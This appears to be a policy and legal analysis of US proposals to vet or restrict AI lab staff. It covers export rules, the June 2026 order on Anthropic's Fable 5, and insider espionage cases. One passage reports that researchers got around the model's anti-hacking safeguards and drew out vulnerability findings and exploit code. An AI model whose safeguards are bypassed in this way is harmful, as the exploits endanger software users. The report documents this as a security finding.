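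Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters about proposals to require US government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant discovery in AI-assisted code-breaking, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

The NSA is concerned that AI has become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. On 2 December, the agency and American technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than previously believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price, and Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer forms of encryption. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, also cites an Axios report that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. If so,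 the rules would cover knowledge that could do damage as soon as it leaked, before banks and software companies had time to replace the vulnerable encryption.

The proposals have already affected the labs, although no public order requires anything of them. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research.

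Reuters could not establish whether the government intends the proposed rules as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA shared a draft with AI companies but did not answer Reuters' questions.

The clearance requirement faces the same legal obstacle as clearing a whole lab, because it is unclear whether officials could classify a weakness that a company discovers with its own money and computers. The simplest solution would be for the labs to do this work under contract to the NSA, which could then classify the results and require cleared staff. Export controls, which the Commerce Department has traditionally used to restrict the spread of cryptographic technology, are another option, but they would limit access by nationality rather than require clearances.

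Deciding who does "sensitive cryptography work" would also be difficult. A narrow rule might apply to a small team that uses AI to attack widely used codes, while a broad one could apply to mathematicians whose work on prime numbers happens to be useful for code-breaking. Even a well-drawn rule for researchers would leave out other employees who can ask a powerful internal model the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to address this in the models themselves, announcing restrictions on their internal and public models in a joint statement on 5 December.

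OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a leading government role in this field. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who could see what, and when. He also called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, so his comments don't show that he supports clearances elsewhere in AI research.

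Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts think controls on this research would hurt national security. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

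Clearances could make the delay much longer. Even the average wait for a first Secret clearance is more than twice that 90-day lead. The NSA could shorten the wait by giving these cases priority or by letting researchers continue while it investigated them. Otherwise, American researchers could spend longer waiting for permission than their foreign competitors need to catch up. A delay would still have some value if it gave companies time to replace weak codes before rivals found the same weaknesses.

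Foreign staff would be affected most. According to Geo News, companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One source said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Permanent residents would face the same problem.

### Help for companies that want it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, is much milder. Section 4(c), the official basis for government-assisted vetting, orders the NSA, the Department of Energy and other agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together, improving data-centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

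The memorandum therefore requires the agencies to seek partnerships, but they could comply without vetting anyone. Companies can refuse to take part, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, likewise describes the effort as voluntary. The memorandum provides no money of its own, since its instructions depend on available funds. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not sue under it to obtain help, and an employee who lost access after a negative government recommendation could not use it to challenge the decision.

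Section 4(c) also leaves the agencies to decide which employees to check, what records to search, whether the employee must consent and how someone could correct a mistake. These choices would determine whether the help resembled an extra reference check or a security clearance.

The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. On 8 December, DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spying, which is the purpose of section 4(c). Such cooperation could include personnel checks or consist entirely of warnings about foreign intelligence operations, so it is not evidence that the government has begun to vet lab employees.

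Companies that sell to the government, especially those that depend on Pentagon contracts, may feel less free to refuse the Pentagon's help with vetting than the word "willing" suggests. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as those on a supplier's power to disable a system that the military uses. It does not list refusing help with vetting as an offence.

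Trust could be a larger obstacle, because a lab that accepted help would have to give security agencies personal information about its staff and take the agencies' advice seriously. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A lab in such a dispute has reason to worry about giving the Pentagon influence over who may work on its models. The Department of Energy might be an easier partner for some companies.

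The memorandum could also increase the number of cleared lab employees. It tells officials to start creating an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government who would help when needed. Reservists who handled classified information would normally need clearances. Crowell & Moring point out that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work, and ask whether companies that do business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could come to be informally expected to participate. The clearances would cover reservists' work for the government but would not control access to their employers' own models.

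A later President could withdraw the memorandum, so lasting arrangements would need an act of Congress. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, urges lawmakers to put the memorandum's main elements into defence and intelligence legislation. His list includes rules on autonomous weapons, testing, limits on surveillance, and funding for talent and computing power, but not personnel vetting.

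Just Security proposes a narrower law aimed at California's background-check disclosure rules, which Lyons criticised before the Senate. Congress would override those rules, and similar ones in other states, for defined sensitive AI roles and leave workers' other protections in place. Unlike the executive order that Harris and Harris suggest, an act of Congress could clearly displace state law. The proposed law would also remove one of the few ways a candidate could discover and correct a false accusation. How many people lost that protection would depend on how Congress defined a sensitive role.

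## Rules that restrict access by nationality

Export law restricts access based on a person's citizenship and residence, and officials consider the individual only if an employer applies for a licence. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic also used export powers but went much further than the usual rules.

### How talking to a colleague becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, and its regulation *Part 734* sets their scope. Under Part 734, a company makes a "deemed export" when it lets a foreign person in the United States see or receive controlled technology or source code. The law treats this as an export to that person's country, even if the company sends nothing abroad. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design or a manufacturing process.

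A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the information, or when somebody passes it on to them in speech or writing. An engineer can therefore make an export by explaining a design to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard, though working in the same building does not count as a release. Sharing a password also requires authorisation if the engineer knows it will give someone access to controlled files they are not allowed to see.

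BIS explains in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, that the deemed export rule lets a company employ any foreigner with the right to work in the United States, but requires a licence before the company releases certain technology to that person. BIS justifies the rule by arguing that working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to disclose technical know-how.

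Many releases need no licence. A company needs one only if it would need a licence to send the same technology to the person's country, and much commercial technology can go to most destinations without one. Published information and basic research intended for publication are outside the rule, so a lab can discuss a published paper with anyone. The rule also excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read), so a foreign employee can use an ordinary program at work without causing a deemed export.

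Before June 2026, these rules did not restrict access to Anthropic's newest models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. They could still apply to particular answers from a model, so a foreign researcher who had trained a commercial model for years without needing a licence could need one to read the results of a single safety test.

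### Which country a person belongs to

The Commerce rules assign a foreign person to the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. A company that shares technology with her is exporting to the United Kingdom, whether she is in London, visiting Germany or working in the United States. The same is true if she becomes a British citizen and keeps her Indian passport. If someone's status is unclear, BIS weighs their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

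The exemption for permanent residents of the United States fits this logic, since a green-card holder's most recent permanent residency is American and the technology therefore stays in the country in legal terms. The rule also exempts refugees and people with asylum, as defined in the part of immigration law that forbids discrimination in hiring. Exemption depends only on legal status, so it applies equally to a Chinese green-card holder whose parents live in Shanghai and to one whose whole family has moved to California.

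### Applying for a licence

Each license application covers one person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security returns any that list several, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The employer sends copies of the person's passport, visa and work permit, a technology control plan, and a letter of explanation. The letter gives the address where the technology will be released, identifies the technology by its number on the control list, and explains what the person will do with it, for which "for research purposes" is too vague.

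The résumé must list the employee's degrees, jobs, publications and military service and explain any gaps. BIS uses it to judge whether the technology might reach someone who should not have it. Its policy is to approve the application if it finds no unacceptable risk of that happening and the employer accepts the conditions. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without authorisation, and the employer must report each year on the employee's job and immigration status. The licence lapses if the employee's visa lapses, and the company no longer needs a licence if the employee gets a green card.

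This procedure suits an engineer who will work on one production line for several years better than it suits an AI researcher. The letter must define the technical limits of the job, so a researcher who changed projects might need a new licence. The number of applications would also be a problem. The illustrative lab of 5,000 people described earlier, with 1,000 staff on work visas, would have to file 1,000 applications if all the visa holders needed access to a controlled model. Just Security's article on foreign talent notes that the employer must keep each person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

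Labs can share some technology with citizens of partner countries without an individual licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A French researcher might start at once on a project for which an equally qualified Chinese colleague would have to wait for a licence.

### The stricter rules for arms

The State Department administers a separate, stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data needed to make them. Releasing that data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship" or holds permanent residency, according to the text reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile.

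Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, compares the two tests. An engineer who grew up in China, moved to Toronto and gave up her Chinese citizenship for Canadian citizenship is Canadian under the Commerce rules but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. Neither set of rules would restrict her if she became an American citizen or permanent resident.

Her former citizenship matters because the State Department has a policy of refusing licences for certain countries. The list reproduced by FindLaw is Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Under the Commerce rules, an employer with good safeguards might get a licence for a Chinese researcher with a strong résumé, but it should expect a refusal under ITAR.

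Few people at an AI lab work on weapons, but a lab cannot always know in advance whether a model's answer will contain technical data that ITAR covers. Just Security suggests keeping the affected employees away from work designed to draw out such answers, including some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, while letting them use the models for other purposes. This would exclude far fewer people than a general bar on foreigners, but a safety team would still lose any Chinese specialist who lacked a green card.

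### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

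After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June telling it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order covered the company's own employees who were foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards. Executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a New York Times account relayed by NDTV.

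Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, Americans lost access to both models too. The company's older models stayed available.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's legal analysis concludes that the letter's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly.

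The June order went well beyond the ordinary deemed-export rule. Under that rule, the need for a licence depends on the researcher's country, so a British researcher and a Chinese researcher may face different requirements. The order required a licence for both. It also restricted access to the models, although users do not normally see a model's weights or source code.

Barring foreigners was a poor remedy for the flaw Amazon had found, because Americans could exploit it just as easily. The department may have chosen this remedy because export law let it act quickly against foreign users but gave it no comparable power over Americans at home. Anthropic also disputed that the flaw was serious, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

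Officials may also have worried about insider threats and the theft of model weights. *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, connected the order with growing concern in Washington about both. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had recently asked officials how the country could protect weights from China. But the story offers no evidence that the department was thinking of Anthropic's staff when it wrote the letter, and the talks that followed centred on the model's safeguards.

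The order confused the company's employees. Managers' explanations changed several times, according to the New York Times, and some workers initially heard that foreign companies could get access. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Others wondered whether the dispute would disrupt the company's plans to go public. These messages show that staff were worried, but not how much research the company lost. The restriction lasted 18 days and covered two models, so it was a mild test of permanently excluding foreign staff.

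Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote on the first night that if the order applied to every lab, developing frontier models might even become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. That would happen only if the department refused licences and the labs could not reorganise their work around US persons. But each person normally needs a separate application, so even a department willing to grant licences could have delayed a large part of a lab's research.

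More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that the models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, and that Chinese models were only months behind. They concluded that taking the best defensive tools away from American companies would help the country's adversaries. Their argument concerned customers rather than lab employees.

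On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, to warn it quickly about ways around their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry security standard. None of the published commitments concerned the nationality or vetting of Anthropic's employees.

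### Earlier talk of a bar at every lab

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that administration officials had already floated a wider restriction, which would have barred foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models. It said industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. Just Security relays this report without naming the officials, so it is hard to judge how close the idea came to adoption.

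The executive order that emerged set up voluntary government reviews of new models. According to the Daily Herald's *Anthropic shuts down newest AI model after US bans foreign use*, it expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing a licence requirement on two models under a different law. The Information reported that the letter revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign staff.

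Although the controls were lifted, the department still has the power to impose them. The settlement covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the department could send a similar letter about another model from any lab. A company with many foreign researchers can prepare by recording which employees are US persons and making sure it can restrict a model to them. Anthropic had difficulty sorting its customers, which shows why such preparation matters, although an employer should find it much easier to establish the status of its own staff.

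### The Energy Department's laboratories

The government has more experience of restricting foreigners at its own research sites. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from basic physics to nuclear weapons design. In December 2024 Congress was about to vote on a ban covering the three national security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Ambrose, 2024). The ban took effect on 15 April 2025.

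The current law, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from all areas closed to the public at these laboratories, nuclear weapons factories and sites that support naval reactors. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, even if they are also citizens of one of the four countries.

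The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that the person's admission serves national security and will not reveal classified information or nuclear secrets. A check of FBI and intelligence records must also have found no undisclosed links to the country's military or intelligence services. Citizens of other countries on the department's list of sensitive countries need only pass the records check, which Congress wants finished within 15 days.

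This law is much narrower than the June order. It names four countries, while the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies. It also governs entry to physical sites that serve the nuclear weapons programme. A similar rule for an AI lab would have to cover remote access too, because an employee can use a model without entering the building where it runs.

The 14 other laboratories have no such ban, and some lawmakers want to extend it to them. At a Senate hearing in February 2025, Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary at the department, argued that existing procedures give officials and laboratory staff too much discretion. He added that Chinese law requires every Chinese citizen to give the state information on demand. Geraldine Richmond, another former under secretary, warned that rivals might recruit people the laboratories dismissed to comply with the ban, according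 to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to go further and deny Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology". They were worried about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses the laboratories for AI research. In their letter, they put the number of Chinese nationals approved for access in fiscal year 2024 at about 3,200, not counting permanent residents (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026).

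The senators gave three reasons why vetting would not be enough. They said that the department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up with the number of Chinese applicants, that China hides its citizens' links to the Communist Party, and that the Chinese state can compel even a scientist with no such links to reveal what they know. The third is their strongest reason for preferring a ban, because hiring more investigators would ease the staff shortage but would not help with a scientist who is honest when vetted and comes under pressure later. Continuing checks could catch some of these cases, but only if the pressure left signs that investigators could find.

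Taken literally, a ban on "Chinese nationals" would also cover green-card holders, whom current law exempts. The senators do not say in their letter whether they intended this, but they mention that hundreds or even thousands of Chinese green-card holders may work at the laboratories.

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025. By June 2026 Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), published by Lee's office. A House version followed in August. It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories and end the access of those already approved, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*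 (2026). The Energy Secretary could grant waivers when the benefits outweighed the risks.

The bill would not cover private AI companies. The government decides who may enter its own laboratories, but it needs a legal basis, such as export controls, a contract or a new statute, to exclude researchers from a company's offices or models.

### Four employees under three rules

The table shows what would happen to four people at the same frontier lab if the lab required clearances, if it released controlled technology under the ordinary Commerce rules, or if an order like that of 12 June covered its models. The first is an Indian citizen who works in San Francisco on a visa and has never held residency elsewhere. The second is a Chinese citizen with a green card. The third is a Canadian with no other nationality who works in the London office. The fourth was born in Iran and is now an American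 citizen.

| | Clearance requirement | Ordinary deemed-export rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian on a work visa | Shut out | Needs a licence if the technology requires one for India | Shut out without a licence |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Shut out | Unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| Canadian in London | Shut out | Usually unaffected if the London office may have the technology | Shut out without a licence |
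| American citizen born in Iran | Can apply | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The clearance requirement excludes three of the four because they are not American citizens. The narrow exception for non-citizens might help the Indian or the Canadian on a particular government project, but not with the lab's everyday work.

The June order probably does not cover permanent residents (green-card holders), but this is uncertain because the government did not publish the text. Just Security describes the order as applying to "foreign persons", a legal term that excludes permanent residents. Anthropic wrote "foreign national", which in ordinary usage includes them. The legal term is more likely to apply because the department was using export law.

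The lab must be allowed to send the technology to the United Kingdom before it can share it with the Canadian there. Sharing it with her then counts as a "deemed reexport" to Canada. BIS waives this second step for regular employees who are citizens only of certain partner countries, including Canada. The June order made no such exception for allies. According to Just Security, it required a licence for exports to every destination, so even an American colleague in London might have needed one.

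The London office could also have more freedom than the San Francisco one to employ people from countries outside this group. If the office is allowed to have the technology, it can in principle share it with such employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, business ties or payments. Under the regulation, nationality alone does not prohibit access in these cases. An employer in the United States cannot use this screening in place of a deemed-export licence. A foreign researcher might therefore need a licence in San Francisco for work that she could do in London once her employer had screened her.

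The American born in Iran is eligible under all three rules, although a clearance investigator may ask about relatives there. ITAR's policy of refusing licences for Iran would not bar him, because its test of past citizenship applies only to foreign persons.

The June order would thus have kept out a Canadian while probably letting in a citizen of China, the country that worries American officials most. If the Indian researcher received a green card, the export restrictions would stop applying to him the same day, even though his relatives, foreign contacts and work had not changed. He would still need citizenship to apply for a clearance.

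## Espionage and theft by employees of AI companies

People who want to require security clearances for lab employees, or to keep foreigners away from advanced models, usually argue that foreign states want what the labs hold and that employees are a practical way to get it. The first claim is easy to accept because model weights and training methods are valuable. The public evidence for the second consists of a few criminal cases, some lawsuits between companies and a great deal of concern from officials.

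### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates. He was not authorized to enter the room or join the meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

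Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that prosecutors allege Alfozan prepared by using a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives. They also allege that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. On 5 October he allegedly returned to the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found his unattended bag in another room, with his wallet and a second, similar recorder inside. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

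Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. The charge does not involve spying for anyone, although the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded to the arrest by promising to protect American technology from "foreign threats". OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026).

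The suspicion of espionage comes mainly from Alfozan's contacts. Prosecutors say he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project. Alfozan seemed to agree that his country needed him, but said he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. He had also bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby, and the FBI arrested him three days before the flight. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*, which gives these details, reports that by late October the FBI was considering charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. One possibility was that he had gathered information to offer to Saudi Arabia without anyone recruiting him.

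By late November prosecutors had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. Many included discussions of possible trade secrets. If the dates are right, the recording began weeks before anyone installed the device that OpenAI found. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

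The espionage theory has found less support in court. Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, but granted it on 24 November on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. When he was released, Alfozan still faced only the interception charge. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

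Alfozan is a permanent resident, so the ordinary deemed-export rule would not have restricted his work, and an order like the one Anthropic received in June probably would not have either. A requirement that all staff hold clearances would have kept him out.

A check of his career before hiring would probably have reassured OpenAI. An online profile matching his name lists jobs at Meta, an AI start-up and a venture capital firm, and studies at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A government investigator might have raised questions, because they would have asked about foreign business ties, and CNBC describes him as a venture partner at a Saudi firm that lists a prince as a fellow partner. But the reported messages date from 2025 and 2026, so the attempt to recruit him may have begun after OpenAI hired him. His alleged method required little more than access to the building,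 so a cleaner or a visiting contractor could have planted the same device. OpenAI stopped it by searching the room.

### Convictions at Google and Twitter

The clearest example of an employee stealing AI technology for use in China is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. A competitor could use such information to build better computing systems, but would not get a working model from it.

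Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began copying the files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

Google noticed further uploads in December 2023, when Ding was in China. He told the company he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

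A check in 2019 could not have found the companies that Ding became involved with three years later. Checks during his employment would have had a better chance. People with clearances must report foreign travel and outside work, and a lab could require the same of staff with access to valuable files. Ding might have lied, but Google could have compared his reports with his travel, badge and network records. Prosecutors described Ding as a Chinese national, but that leaves open whether he had a green card and therefore whether an export-law bar would have stopped him.

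Outside AI, a case at Twitter shows that a government can recruit people already working at an American technology company. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* sets out charges that two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. Abouammo was an American citizen who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Alzabarah was a Saudi engineer, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023). A jury convicted Abouammo and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, though the court later resentenced him.

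The Twitter case makes the FBI's suspicion of Saudi involvement at OpenAI more reasonable, but it is not evidence against Alfozan. It also weakens the argument for relying on citizenship, because Abouammo could have worked at a lab that employed only Americans and would have been eligible to apply for a clearance.

### Employees who leave for a rival

Many disputes over stolen secrets involve competing American companies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files to a personal system in July, around the time he sold several million dollars of company shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. The company said it found the copying in its security records and that Li admitted taking files. The lawsuit did not depend on his immigration status or any link to a foreign government.

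xAI later sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of recruiting staff to obtain secrets. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, finding that xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but gave the company permission to revise it.

Apple has also brought a trade-secret case against OpenAI, which has hired former Apple employees. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*, OpenAI argues that Apple encouraged staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which made it hard for departing employees to separate their own files from the company's. One former employee, Liu, says he opened Apple documents after leaving only to help former colleagues who kept contacting him. Another, Tan, says he returned his prototypes and kept only non-confidential material. None of these arguments concerns nationality.

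Background checks before hiring would have helped little in either dispute. Li's alleged motive was a job offer that came after xAI had hired him, and Tan had spent 24 years at Apple. Companies can reduce such losses more directly by recovering devices, closing accounts and checking for large downloads when somebody resigns, but they cannot remove what a departing researcher remembers. If that researcher joins a Chinese company instead of an American one, an otherwise ordinary job change becomes a national security concern, even if no one copied a file.

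### What worries officials and the labs

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a court that Anthropic's employment of people with ties to China was a security concern. His statement was part of the lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so the Pentagon had an interest in presenting it as dangerous. China's ability to pressure its citizens is a reason for concern, but employing people whom China might pressure does not mean that a company has lost secrets through them.

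Senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana have written to major technology and AI companies, demanding answers about whether employees with ties to China could reach the most advanced American technology, according to Ainauten's *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. "Ties" can mean citizenship, relatives, a former employer or a university degree. A company that counted only Chinese citizens would miss an American with a secret stake in a Chinese start-up, but would include a researcher who left China as a student and has no business interests there.

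The labs' own precautions are better evidence that the threat is real, because they cost money and slow the labs' work. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and made a former FBI agent its head of corporate security, while Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays these details from the Financial Times. OpenAI has also put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building used by its superintelligence team.

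In documents filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk in such filings, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened.

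Checks before hiring are also most likely to succeed against false identities. An employer can verify documents, interview a candidate in person and speak to former colleagues it has found independently. It can discover that an applicant never attended the university on their résumé without access to intelligence files. Pressure on an existing employee is much harder to detect, since the person may have been honest when hired.

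### Losses that employee vetting would not prevent

A foreign state can get a lab's technology without help from anyone who works there. The table lists the main routes and how vetting staff might affect each one.

| Route | Example | What employee vetting could do |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies files | Ding at Google | Help, mainly through checks after hiring |
| A departing employee takes files or knowledge to a rival | The allegations against Li at xAI | Little |
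| A contractor misuses access | The April 2026 misuse of Anthropic's models | Nothing unless the rule covers contractors |
| A hacker breaks in from outside | The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system | Little, unless an employee is helping |
| A rival trains on a model's answers | The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Nothing |

In early 2023, a hacker entered an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, the New York Times reported the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. More thorough vetting of those employees would not have kept the hacker out, but limiting who discussed what, and where, might have reduced the damage.

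In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Checks on customers and limits on unusual patterns of use could hinder distillation of this kind. Security clearances for Anthropic's employees would not, because the companies allegedly acted as customers, using the same service that Anthropic sells to everybody else.

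An insider could steal things that distillation cannot provide. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, and it transfers some of a model's abilities without revealing its weights or the full method behind it. An employee might supply an unreleased model, a cheaper way to train a future model, or the results of a dangerous-capability test. Insiders are therefore most valuable to a state that wants to know what a lab will do next. Distillation may be easier and less risky for a company that mainly wants to imitate a product already on sale.

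Spies can also gather information about employees without recruiting them. Arab News' *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a Russian with stalking staff at Palantir, which sells data software to military and intelligence agencies. Such surveillance could help a foreign state choose whom to approach or blackmail. Background checks do not help employees targeted in this way, but a lab can warn staff, protect them and make it easy to report an approach.

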